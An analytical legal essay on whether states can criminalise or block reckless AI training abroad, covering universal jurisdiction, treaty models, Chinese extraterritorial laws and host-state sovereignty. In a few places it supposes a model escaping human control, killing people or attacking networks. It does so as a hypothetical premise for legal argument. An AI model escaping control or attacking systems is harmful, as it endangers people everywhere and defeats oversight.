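In April 2000 a Belgian investigating judge issued an international arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches inciting racial hatred. Belgian law covered war crimes and crimes against humanity wherever they occurred. Yerodia was not Belgian, had not acted in Belgium and was not there when the judge issued the warrant, and none of the alleged victims was Belgian.

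In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002), Congo first argued that Belgium had no right to exercise universal jurisdiction, but later relied only on Yerodia's immunity as a serving minister. The judges therefore decided the case on immunity and ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant.

Several judges discussed universal jurisdiction anyway, and they disagreed. The court's president, Guillaume (2002), in *Separate opinion of President Guillaume*, recognised piracy as the only true example in customary law and rejected Belgium's claim over a suspect who was not even in the country. Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal (2002), in *Joint separate opinion of Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal*, found no established practice of prosecuting without any link, but did not conclude that it was unlawful. They would allow it for the most heinous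 crimes if the prosecutor was independent and had first offered the case to the suspect's own state. Van den Wyngaert, in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Van den Wyngaert*, found no rule against Belgium's claim. (Belgium had chosen her for the case, as the court's rules allowed.)

These judges were divided over universal jurisdiction even for crimes that nearly every government condemns, and A would be asking for it over work that many governments encourage.

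### The Nuclear Terrorism Convention

States often deal with cross-border crimes by treaty instead. Each party promises to criminalize certain acts, and either to prosecute suspects it finds on its territory or to extradite them to a state that will. This duty comes from the treaty and binds only its parties, unlike universal jurisdiction. The two can look alike because the prosecuting state may have no link to the crime except the suspect's presence.

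The *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005) is the most useful comparison for AI, since it also concerns a technology that could kill large numbers of people. It covers anyone who "unlawfully and intentionally" possesses radioactive material, or makes a nuclear or radioactive device, in order to kill or seriously injure people or to substantially damage property or the environment. It also covers attempts, threats and accomplices.

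Each party must establish jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory, on its ships and aircraft, and by its nationals anywhere. It may also establish jurisdiction over other offences, such as those against its nationals or those meant to coerce its government. If a suspect is on its territory and it does not extradite her, it must be able to try her. *Criminalization Requirements and Other Relevant Provisions* (2023), a leaflet from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, explains that the Convention mostly leaves purely domestic cases to the state concerned.

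A party to a treaty may sometimes use it to try a citizen of a state that never joined. In *United States v. Yousef* (2003), an American appeals court considered the bombing of a Philippine airliner on its way to Japan. The court held that terrorism did not fall under universal jurisdiction, partly because states had not agreed on a definition. But it upheld the charge, relying partly on a treaty on aircraft sabotage. States that have not joined such a treaty can reasonably object to its use against their citizens, and state practice varies.

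### Is reckless training a similar crime?

A's best argument starts from the *Eichmann* judgment. The judges said that international crimes damage vital international interests, threaten the security of the international community and violate moral values that civilised nations share. A model that escaped human control and killed people in every country would certainly do the first two. Other states would also have no court to turn to if B refused to stop a dangerous run.

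No treaty or custom makes dangerous AI training an international crime. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that human extinction by AI would probably qualify as a crime against humanity, but that argument covers the disaster rather than the training. Crimes against humanity also normally require the accused to knowingly take part in a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and an engineer who launches a training run is not doing that.

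Fair warning is also a problem. Eichmann objected that Israel was trying him under a law it had passed after his crimes. The judges replied that he must have known he was violating deeply rooted moral values. An engineer whose work is legal, and whose colleagues disagree about the risk, could honestly say that she did not know she was violating any such values.

States also have not agreed on how much computation makes training dangerous. A's statute sets the limit at 10^26 operations, while a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, sets it at 10^24. The ten thousand chips in B would reach the treaty's limit in about 28 hours, and several existing models exceed it.

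The mental element is an even bigger difficulty. Under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, damaging a reactor in a way that risks a release of radiation is an offence only if the person intends to cause harm or to coerce someone, so running a reactor carelessly does not qualify. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, a Soviet court imprisoned some of the plant's managers, but other European countries did not claim universal jurisdiction over them, although the fallout had reached their farms. It is hard to see why a training run that has hurt nobody should be a universal crime if the managers' conduct was not.

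A proponent of universal jurisdiction over reckless AI development could argue that international criminal law sometimes punishes carelessness. A military commander can be guilty if he should have known that his troops were committing war crimes and failed to stop them, but only if the troops actually committed those crimes.

The lack of harm would matter less if the company had intended harm. The Convention covers people who have only obtained radioactive material, if they have a harmful purpose. A group that trained a model to attack hospitals worldwide would resemble those people much more closely than the company in B does.

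B's permission also distinguishes the company from pirates, who obey no government. Before most naval powers gave up privateering in 1856, a privateer who robbed enemy ships with his government's commission was not a pirate. A licence from B would give the engineers there similar authorization. The piracy argument would fit a data centre on a ship without a flag much better, since no state would have ordinary responsibility for it.

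### How a customary rule could develop

The slave trade shows that a legal and profitable industry can become an international crime. Britain banned the trade for its subjects in 1807, and its navy later captured a French slave ship off Africa. In *The Le Louis* (1817), a British judge released the ship because the trade was not yet a crime under the law of nations. Britain spent the following decades persuading other countries to sign treaties against the trade.

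A customary rule on AI training would need both settled state practice and a belief among states that the law allows it. Many states would have to pass laws covering foreigners who train models abroad, and some would have to enforce them against people with no link to the prosecuting state. The suspects' governments would have to accept these trials, or at least not protest. The prosecuting states would also have to justify the trials as a legal right, not just on political grounds.

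Domestic bans on reckless AI development would not be enough to establish universal jurisdiction over it. Nearly every country punishes murder, but that does not give each of them jurisdiction over murders committed anywhere in the world.

Whether a customary rule forms depends on which countries support it as well as how many. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that a rule could form quickly if state practice was extensive and almost uniform, including among the states whose interests were specially affected. For frontier AI, these are above all the United States and China. If fifty other countries claimed jurisdiction but both of these protested, a rule would probably not form. Even if one did, a state that had objected consistently from the start could be exempt from it.

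United Nations resolutions could help establish universal jurisdiction. The *Eichmann* judges relied on two from 1946, in which the General Assembly affirmed the principles of the Nuremberg trials and declared genocide an international crime. A similar resolution on reckless AI development would be evidence of what states believe the law to be, but the evidence would be weak without prosecutions.

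*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* suggests another route, through the human rights bodies that already hear complaints against governments. It argues that states have a duty to cooperate against the threat from AI. If B has such a duty, people might be able to bring a complaint against B for neglecting it, but that would not make B's engineers criminals or give A's courts jurisdiction over them.

### Jurisdiction in the draft AI treaties

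A treaty could create the missing offence much faster than custom could. The MIRI draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would initially put the United States and China in charge. Each party would ban the development the treaty prohibits within its "borders and jurisdictions", refuse to let any entity within its jurisdiction carry it out, and punish domestic researchers who did prohibited research.

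The draft's notes discuss a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each country would have to stop its part of any prohibited research. If countries A, B, C and D all joined, similar duties would cover almost everyone in the running example, and nobody would need universal jurisdiction.

The word "jurisdictions" is vague, however. It could include a party's citizens abroad, but does not clearly require the party to regulate them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is better on this point because it requires each party to apply its criminal ban to its own nationals anywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a worldwide moratorium, takes some of its principles from that convention.

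Under the MIRI draft, parties would not have to enforce the ban against countries that stayed out, but they would have to help, or at least not obstruct, others' reasonable efforts to do so. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the fifteen articles includes no duty to prosecute or extradite suspects. The draft relies instead on chip controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks. MIRI argues elsewhere that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could be effective without every country. That may be true in practice, but a treaty cannot remove the legal rights of a state that never signed it.

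It seems odd to plan for bombing a data centre but not for trying the people who run it, though Scher and colleagues do suggest in a footnote that parties might extend crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks" to develop superintelligence at humanity's expense. This would exclude people who are only reckless. Another clause treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. That presumption may work between governments, but a criminal court should let an engineer rebut it with evidence of her actual purpose.

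A better offence would be knowingly training a model above the agreed limit without permission. The prosecutor would have to prove what the engineer knew about the training run, but not what she believed about existential risk. If the treaty added a duty to prosecute or extradite, an engineer who broke the ban in B could not safely move to another member state.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

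The two governments are still far from such a treaty. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports a new channel for AI safety. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes the result more modestly, as a promise to keep talking and to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump wanted to leave regulation "exactly where it is".

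Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The mood was friendly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

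None of this limits civilian training or makes anyone criminally liable for it. The talks could serve as evidence that both governments take the danger seriously, but not that they accept foreign trials of their engineers.

### Politically motivated prosecutions

States have good reason not to accept universal jurisdiction over reckless AI development. As with the protective principle, a government could use prosecutions to hold back foreign competitors. Even without a conviction, a warrant could stop those competitors' engineers from travelling. Guillaume feared that universal jurisdiction would cause judicial chaos and let powerful states act arbitrarily in the name of the international community.

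Belgium and Spain both narrowed their universal jurisdiction laws under foreign pressure, even though the accusations were much graver than reckless AI development. Victims and campaigners had used Belgium's law to file complaints against Israeli, Palestinian and American leaders. In 2003 the US defence secretary suggested that NATO might have to hold its meetings outside Brussels, and Belgium soon restricted the law to cases with a link to the country. Spain narrowed its law in 2014, after a Spanish court ordered the arrest of a former Chinese president over abuses in Tibet.

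Trials could also make AI less safe. Researchers who feared arrest might stay away from international safety meetings, and companies might keep fewer records of the risks they discuss. But a developer who ignores clear evidence of danger should not escape punishment just because the host state wants the investment.

The safeguards that Higgins and her colleagues proposed would help, especially offering the case to the suspect's own state first. But if that state had licensed the training, it would probably decline to prosecute, and the dispute would start again. A treaty could require an international body to confirm a violation before anyone was charged. In the MIRI draft, that body would be a council on which the United States and China each have a veto, so it would be least likely to act against the countries with the most advanced developers.

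## Chinese laws that reach AI activity abroad

China has laws that apply to foreigners abroad. None of the main ones forbids AI training, because China wrote them to protect personal data, computer networks and the state, and to control exports. But several are so broad that Chinese officials could apply them to a training run in another country.

### Five clauses that apply abroad

| Clause | Foreign conduct it covers | Closest basis |
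|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021), Article 3 | Handling data about people in China in order to sell them something or analyse their behaviour | Territory and effects |
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 2 | Handling data in a way that harms China's security, the public interest, or the rights of its citizens or organisations | Effects and the protective principle |
| Export Control Law (2020), Article 44 | Breaking Chinese export rules and so endangering China's security and interests or hindering its non-proliferation duties | Protective principle |
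| Cybersecurity Law (as amended from January 2026), Article 77 | Activities that endanger China's network security | Effects and the protective principle |
| Hong Kong National Security Law (2020), Article 38 | Offences under that law against Hong Kong by people who are not permanent residents | Protective principle |

The Personal Information Protection Law makes the most conventional claim to jurisdiction, because the data must concern people in China. Suppose a developer abroad trains a language model on millions of posts from Chinese social media but does not offer the model in China. The law would probably not apply, because the developer sells nothing to the people who wrote the posts, and learning general patterns of language is unlikely to count as analysing their behaviour. The law would apply if the developer wanted the model to predict what particular people in China will buy.

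The Data Security Law can apply even if the data is not Chinese and does not concern anyone in China. "Handling" includes collecting, storing, using and processing data, so any training run counts as handling. The handling must cause harm, but Article 2, unlike the effects doctrine, does not require the harm to be substantial. If a foreign developer copied a Chinese novelist's book to train a model, she could argue that the training harmed her rights, and jurisdiction on that basis would be passive personality jurisdiction.

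Before 2026, the Cybersecurity Law's clause on foreign conduct covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, that had serious consequences. An amendment extended it to any foreign activity that endangers China's network security, but the authorities can freeze the offender's assets or impose similar sanctions only if the consequences are serious. The amendment also added an article on AI, which promises state support for research and closer monitoring of risks but places no duties on developers abroad.

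Article 38 applies the Hong Kong law's offences of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces to conduct abroad. In July 2020, a month after the law took effect, Chinese state media reported that the Hong Kong police wanted Samuel Chu, an American citizen who had lobbied the US Congress. Sabotaging electricity or communications systems can be terrorism under this law, but only if the person aims to coerce a government or intimidate the public for political ends, and a commercial developer has no such aim.

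Article 44 of the Export Control Law applies only when a foreigner has broken another rule. China's most ambitious rule of this kind concerns rare earths.

### The rare-earth rule

China dominates the production of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and in sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which chip factories deposit thin films. On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) announced that foreign companies would need its permission to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), usually called Announcement 61, covers foreign-made magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing the magnets if listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the item's value.

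If a Dutch company sold a $5,000 motor assembly with a controlled magnet to a South Korean chip factory, it would need a Chinese licence under Announcement 61 if the assembly contained at least $5 worth of Chinese rare earths, or 0.1% of its value. The usual American threshold is 25%, which is 250 times as high. Like the American foreign direct product rule, Announcement 61 also has a technology test. A listed item needs a licence if its foreign maker used Chinese rare-earth technology to produce it.

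AI chips are not on the list, so the rule would affect AI mainly through the factories that make chips. MOFCOM would decide case by case on applications for items used to develop or produce logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with at least 256 layers, and for items used in research on AI with potential military uses. It would normally refuse applications for items that could improve "potential military capabilities". AI with military uses might well improve those capabilities, so officials would have considerable freedom to choose between case-by-case review and refusal.

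According to China Daily, a ministry spokesperson defended the rule on security grounds, arguing that military use of these materials had undermined non-proliferation. This argument relies on the protective principle, and it is much stronger for a shipment to a missile factory than for one to an ordinary chip plant.

The two parts of the rule that cover foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025 but have never taken effect. After Xi and Trump met in South Korea, China suspended its October controls for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 as part of its trade negotiations with the United States, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The entry *China* in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures gives 11 January 2027 as the rule's new starting date.

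### Founders who leave with their technology

China's new rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. China can now use a different article to regulate each step when founders start an AI company in Beijing, put it under a new holding company in Singapore, move their engineers there and later sell the business to an American buyer, much as Manus's founders did. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* translates these articles.

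When the founders exchange their Chinese company for shares in the Singapore one, they make an outbound investment under Article 2, which covers individuals who live in China as well as companies. Song, Yu and colleagues note that the government will set out the details for individuals in separate measures.

Moving the engineers falls under Article 13, which prohibits an investor from transferring technology that China bans from export, or restricted technology without permission. Transfer includes sending technical staff abroad, training people there or giving remote guidance. The article covers only technology on China's control lists. In 2020 China added speech recognition and recommendation algorithms to those lists, which complicated the proposed sale of TikTok. A founder could still use general knowledge of how to train a model, but that knowledge may be hard to separate from a restricted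 technique.

The sale to the American buyer may need a security review under Article 15, which applies to later transfers of overseas assets as well as the original investment. Haynes Boone's *China's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* concludes that Article 15 covers all future sales of overseas assets by Chinese companies, and important licences for technology they hold abroad. This would give China a more direct basis for blocking a sale like Manus's than the foreign-investment rules it used in April.

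If an investment is prohibited, officials can order the investor to stop, sell the shares and give up any unlawful gains. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* puts the fine for refusing to comply at 5% to 10% of the investment. The fine on a $10 million investment would be at most $1 million, so a founder with a valuable company would probably worry more about the forced sale.

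For *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*, Lim and Loo (2026) interviewed people who advise Chinese firms in Singapore. A podcaster who works with AI founders said the founders were largely unfazed by the rules because they already expected limits on moving talent and data. A lawyer thought AI firms would seek more approvals when in doubt, which would slow their investments.

These rules are mostly territorial, because they apply to investors "within" China. The rules resemble the conditions that A could place on a developer before it leaves, and China's claim over a company that has moved would weaken with time, as A's would. A founder who emigrates first and then starts a new company with foreign money does not seem to be an investor within China, though she is still not allowed to take controlled technology with her.

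### An "appropriate connection" to China

State Council Decree 835, in force since 13 April 2026, is mainly about resisting foreign laws, but Article 4 also gives the Chinese government a right to exercise jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" to China, to protect the country's interests and the rights of its citizens and organisations. An English translation of Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) renders the phrase as "appropriate nexus".

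CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, describes Article 4 as an empowering provision, separate from the basis for countermeasures. The article creates no offence. The government must act under Chinese laws or treaties, or on the basis of reciprocity, so in most cases officials would still need another statute, such as the Data Security Law. Reciprocity could be an exception if it lets China copy a foreign state's claim without passing a law.

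The decree does not define "appropriate", which gives the authorities significant flexibility over business decisions made abroad, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The phrase is also not the usual Chinese term for "genuine connection". Liu Yunkai (2024), writing on extending Chinese intellectual property law abroad, calls that requirement 真实联系 and accepts it as a limit.

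China's Civil Procedure Law also uses the term "appropriate connection". Since 2024, Article 276 has let Chinese courts hear some disputes involving foreign defendants on this ground. According to *Other Appropriate Connections*, the Supreme People's Court decided case by case which links were enough. Li Haixin's *Legal Doctrinal Analysis of the Rules of "Appropriate Connection"* (2024) places the test between a requirement of actual connection and the looser American "minimum contacts" standard. But these rules concern adjudicative jurisdiction, and a link that justifies hearing a contract dispute may be too weak to justify punishing a foreign engineer.

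Article 6 of Decree 835 uses the same phrase to judge other states' claims. In *From Legality to Justification*, Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, argues that this test covers the quality of a link as well as its existence. Tang suggests that conduct on a state's territory, meaningful nationality links and substantial effects should normally be enough. Weaker links, such as minor foreign components or a minimal market presence, might need further justification.

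On this reading, "appropriate" could be stricter than "genuine", because a real connection might still be too slight. The reading would also count against Announcement 61, since a magnet part with 0.1% Chinese content is a clear case of a minor foreign component. But Tang is proposing guidance for the Justice Ministry, which need not adopt it or judge China's claims as strictly as foreign ones. Other states can still object if China considers its connection to a training run appropriate but the connection is not genuine.

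When another state claims jurisdiction over the same conduct, the two governments "may" settle the matter under Article 4 through treaties, diplomacy or talks between agencies. The article does not require China to defer to a state with a closer connection to the conduct.

### Four training runs in state B

Suppose that none of the states in the running example is China and the company trains its model in B. China's legal position depends on what the project takes from China.

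If someone copied data from a server in China without a required approval, China could punish the transfer as conduct on its territory. If the company collected public Chinese web pages from B, their origin alone would not give China jurisdiction under either data law. China would have a good claim if the data included stolen military records and the company used them to train a model that plans attacks on Chinese bases. That would harm China's security under the Data Security Law and fit the protective principle.

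**Chinese-made inputs.** If Announcement 61 takes effect, a supplier in D may need a Chinese licence to send parts to a chip factory that serves the project. The duty would fall on the supplier, and the company in B could keep using chips it already had. The Export Control Law also requires end users to make promises about how they will use controlled goods, so China could act if the company had imported controlled Chinese goods directly and broken such a promise. In either case, China would be regulating the goods and would have no general authority over the training.

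**Chinese engineers.** China could forbid its citizens to work on the run, but none of the clauses above does so. The outbound investment rules restrict investors who send engineers abroad with controlled technology. They do not clearly cover an engineer who resigns from a Beijing company and takes a job in B on her own. China could prosecute her if she took controlled code with her, and its travel restrictions might have stopped her from leaving.

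If a project uses nothing and nobody from China but the Chinese government fears the model, the personal information and export laws would not apply. The Data Security Law might, because the training run handles data, but the law's word "harms" suggests damage that has already happened. Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law fits better because it covers activities that "endanger" networks. It would cover a model that the company was training to break into Chinese systems, or perhaps one that had already escaped and attacked them. It is harder to apply to a general fear that a future model could escape human control.

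Chinese officials could still interpret the words more broadly under domestic law. In international law, China would then face the same difficulties as A under the effects doctrine and the protective principle. Article 4 would not remove these difficulties, because the danger itself would have to serve as the "appropriate connection".

If State A prosecuted engineers from Chinese laboratories solely on the ground that their work was dangerous, China could cite reciprocity under Article 4 to do the same to State A's developers.

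### China's criticism of "long-arm jurisdiction"

China has long accused the United States of abusing "long-arm jurisdiction", and in February 2023 its Foreign Ministry published a report on the subject. Dodge's *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part I)* lists the complaints, which include secondary sanctions (penalties on foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned country), demands for evidence held abroad, the law against foreign bribery and criminal cases. China now makes similar complaints about the EU. In May 2026 it used Decree 835 for the first time, declaring an EU subsidy investigation of Chinese companies unjustified.

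Chinese officials give two main reasons why their own laws are different. One is that China is protecting interests that every state may protect. For example, under a law on ethnic unity, in force since July 2026, people abroad can be liable for undermining unity among China's ethnic groups. According to China Daily's *China rejects 'long-arm jurisdiction' criticism of new ethnic unity law* (2026), vice-minister of justice Hu Weilie called this clause a "legitimate sovereign act" and said it followed international practice, because all states may defend their unity, territory and social stability.

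This is essentially the protective principle, which American laws often rely on too, so it does not distinguish China's laws from American ones. The offence in the ethnic unity law is much vaguer than spying or counterfeiting. It could cover a speech or article that is constitutionally protected in the speaker's own country, a situation the Harvard drafters wanted to exclude.

The other reason is that China is defending itself. In answers about Decree 835 translated by CISTEC, a Justice Ministry official said the decree's countermeasures are essentially different from Western abuse of long-arm jurisdiction because they respond to foreign measures that break international law. That is a reasonable defence of a true countermeasure if the foreign measure was unlawful. But it does not explain the Personal Information Protection Law, which applies to companies whose governments have done nothing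 to China.

Self-defence only partly explains Announcement 61, China's rare-earth rule. It came ten days after the United States extended its own restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted-party lists, and it treats subsidiaries in much the same way. But China's licence requirement would also apply to Dutch or South Korean suppliers trading with each other. It would therefore interfere with trade between other countries, which is one of China's own objections to secondary sanctions. Both countries have since suspended their rules.

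China's criticism is more consistent with its narrower laws. A foreign company that sells to people in China or attacks Chinese networks is much more closely linked to China than a Turkish trader who deals with Iran is to the United States. China would therefore find it difficult to object in principle if A regulated only models offered to people in A or trained to attack A's networks. It could object to a statute that covered every large training run in the world without contradicting those narrower laws, but the objection would also raise doubts about its own Data Security Law.

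## The host state's sovereignty

Any host state could make China's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction". Suppose B has licensed the data centre and wants the training run to continue, but A claims to forbid it under its halt statute. B could object that A has no genuine connection with the training, that A is coercing B in a matter B may decide for itself, or that A is enforcing its law on B's territory. Each objection relies on a different rule, so B's best answer depends on what A does.

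### A law without a sufficient link

B can object to the statute as soon as A passes it. If A bases its claim only on a risk that every state shares, B has a good argument that A lacks a genuine connection with the training.

It is hard to say how strong the connection must be, partly because governments rarely explain their protests. In *Jurisdiction Unbound*, a study of how states regulate international business, Nico Krisch (2022) notes that more than twenty states protested against the EU's emissions charge for foreign flights, but that most of their declarations contained no clear legal argument. The one fairly firm limit he finds is that, apart from universal jurisdiction, states hardly ever accept a foreign law about people and events with no concrete link to the state that made it.

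When there is some link, acceptance varies. According to Krisch, governments object more to a law that defeats an important policy of their own, and less to one that follows international standards or requires little, such as a report. A's halt statute would be open to objection on all these grounds. B would more easily tolerate a law that only required the company to send A its safety tests.

### Intervention by coercion

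International law also forbids states from intervening in each other's affairs. In the leading case, *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice (1986) ruled on American support for the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. It held that a state may not use coercion over matters that another state may "decide freely", such as its economic system. Whether to allow AI training seems to be such a matter, provided that B is not breaking an international obligation.

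Coercion is harder to show. A's statute threatens the company and its engineers, not B's government. B could reply that A is usurping its right to govern its own territory, but the recognised bases of jurisdiction allow other states to make law for what happens there too. Few international lawyers think that a foreign statute is in itself an unlawful intervention.

A state may put considerable economic pressure on the host state. Nicaragua complained that the United States had stopped giving it aid, cut its sugar quota by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice did not regard these measures as unlawful intervention, although it found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries. A state could therefore probably refuse to trade with the host state until a data centre there closed, if no treaty prevented this, but it could not arm a group in the host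 state to sabotage the building.

### Enforcement on B's territory

The host state's objection is strongest if another state tries to enforce its own statute on the host's territory. Under the *Lotus* judgment, a state may not do this without the host's permission, which is why Argentina could complain when Israeli agents seized Eichmann there. The host can give permission in a treaty or for a single visit.

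Suppose an official in state A sends a command that disables a company's chips in state B, to make the company obey A's law. This seems to be enforcement in B, even though she never crosses the border. Locking a building's doors by remote control would close it just as effectively as sending an officer to padlock them.

State practice is less consistent. In 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, recorded a password and used it to copy files from computers in Russia. An American judge admitted the evidence, but Russia's security service later charged one of the agents with hacking. In 2019, French police took over a server in France that controlled a network of infected computers and used it to remove malware from about 850,000 of them, many in Latin America. No government appears to have protested, probably because the computers' owners were glad to have the malware removed.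 B, by contrast, would be unlikely to welcome the loss of a training run it had licensed.

States also disagree about what sovereignty forbids in cyberspace. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he did not see a specific rule against cyber operations that fall short of prohibited intervention. France took the opposite view in 2019, treating a foreign state's cyberattack on French systems as a breach of sovereignty. Germany also holds that cyber operations can breach sovereignty, but excludes those with negligible effects. The African Union considers any unauthorised access by a foreign state unlawful.

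The French and German views seem more convincing for a data centre. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that a state infringes another's sovereignty by flying over it without permission, even if the aircraft does no damage. It would be strange if such a flight were unlawful but shutting down ten thousand chips were not. Even if Britain is right, B can rely on the separate rule against enforcement abroad.

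As with the cloud operator's parent, A can avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding a company in A to send the updates or keys that the chips need. If A instead orders the company to send a command that shuts down the chips, the company acts as A's agent in B, and B's objection is much stronger. The chips may stop in either case, so the legal difference could seem artificial to B.

### Two states with authority over one run

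Suppose the company is still incorporated in A. A can forbid it to train the model because the company is A's national, and B can license the same training because it takes place on B's territory. Lawyers call this concurrent jurisdiction. A's ban remains in force despite the licence, and does not oblige B to withdraw it.

One could give priority to the state where the conduct takes place. Canada proposed this to the US Supreme Court in the early 1990s, but Krisch finds practically no legal rules for ranking competing claims. American courts had instead developed a form of comity, the respect that states show for each other's laws without always being legally required to. They weighed the interests of the states involved and sometimes declined to apply American law.

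Section 403 of the 1987 Restatement turned this practice into a legal duty and listed eight factors, including where the activity takes place and has its effects, whom the law is meant to protect, how far other states regulate the activity, and how likely a conflict is. In the running example, the location of the chips favours B and the people at risk in A favour A. Section 403 does not specify how much weight either should have.

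### *Hartford Fire* and the "true conflict" test

In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen American states accused foreign reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, of agreeing not to cover certain environmental insurance policies in the United States. The reinsurers, who were mainly British, answered that their agreement was lawful in Britain.

As Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* recounts, the trial judge and the appeals court weighed the same seven factors, but the judge dismissed the claims and the appeals court revived them. The Supreme Court let the claims continue, five to four. The majority saw no "true conflict", because British law did not require the reinsurers to do what American law prohibited. Justice Scalia, writing for the dissenters, thought that section 403 clearly favoured Britain. But he quoted the parts of the factors that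 favoured Britain and left out some that favoured the United States, such as the effects there.

Under the majority's test, B's licence creates no conflict, since the company can obey both states by stopping the run. The test gives too little weight to permission. B may have studied the risks and decided that the benefits justify them, and A's ban defeats that decision completely. The US government had suggested a somewhat wider test, which seems fairer to B. Under that test, there would also be a conflict if obeying American law would frustrate a clear policy of the foreign government.

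If B ordered the company to continue, there would be a conflict even under the narrow test. American courts may excuse a company for breaking US law under foreign compulsion if it would probably face severe penalties for disobeying the foreign state and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. This gives B a reason to turn its permission into a command, as some states do with blocking statutes.

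Balancing has since lost support. In 2004 the Supreme Court called the case-by-case approach "too complex to prove workable", and the current Restatement treats reasonableness as a guide to interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert criticises this as parochial, because an American court could call a law reasonable even if foreign interests outweighed American ones. He accepts that reasonableness is not a customary rule, having found only two court or agency decisions that supported such a rule, from Germany in 1982 and the United States in 2004. But he thinks it may bind states as a general principle, derived partly from proportionality and the ban on abusing a right. If he is right, A would have to take B's interests seriously but would not always have to yield to them.

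### Power without territory

Even careful balancing of the two states' interests leaves the decision to judges in the state asserting jurisdiction. Krisch calls it paternalistic for a powerful state to weigh another country's interests from afar. In 2003, when American courts were hearing claims against companies over apartheid, South Africa similarly objected that those courts had no responsibility for its well-being.

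Krisch thinks lawyers misunderstand jurisdiction when they see it mainly as a way to divide the world into separate territories. States still use the language of territory, but a link as thin as a ship's visit to a port or a company's sales in a market can now support rules for conduct far away. In practice, the main limit is whether a state can control the company. Apart from the United States and the EU, few states have the markets and agencies to do this often, so Krisch describes the result as global governance by a few powerful states.

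Krisch's account fits much of what happened to Manus and to buyers of American chips. It is less useful for deciding whether A's statute is lawful, because a state's power over a company does not prove that other states accept its claim. But it does show that consultation can leave B without any real say, since A can hear B's views and then impose the compute limit it had already chosen.

A more radical objection is that A's law violates the right of B's people to self-determination. Under the two main human rights covenants, all peoples may freely determine their political status and pursue their economic development. On this argument, that right protects independent countries as well as colonies, and includes choosing the laws that apply at home. A state that makes law for foreigners abroad without their people's consent would therefore be ruling them, even if its aims are good and it never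 enforces the law.

State A could still bind its own citizens. It could also punish State B's engineers for breaking a rule that B had accepted in a treaty or that had become customary law. But it could not rely on the effects doctrine or the protective principle alone to impose a standard that B's people had never accepted.

The self-determination argument overstates existing law. Many countries apply their competition laws to foreign companies, and few governments treat that as a denial of self-determination. The argument is stronger morally, because people in B cannot vote for or against A's legislature. But people in A likewise have no vote on B's decision to license the project. Proponents of the argument answer that A should ask B to prevent the harm, which B may have a legal duty to do.

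### B's duty to prevent harm

The classic case is *Trail Smelter*. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and trees in Washington State, and Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

A could not produce such evidence before a model had hurt anyone, but the duty now also covers risks. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that a risk's significance depends on both the probability and severity of the harm, as the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog explains. A state that ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" of serious or irreversible damage does not meet its duty. Foster notes in *Stringent due diligence under customary international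 law* that customary duties bind states that have left or never joined the relevant treaties. B could not escape such a duty just because there is no treaty on AI.

B can reply that the opinion was about the environment. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities also cover harm to people and property, and they expressly include risks with a low probability of disaster. But they apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". An explosion at the data centre would qualify, but it is debatable whether hospital shutdowns caused over the internet by an escaped model would. In UN discussions, states have also described the duty to stop harmful cyber operations from their territory as a voluntary norm.

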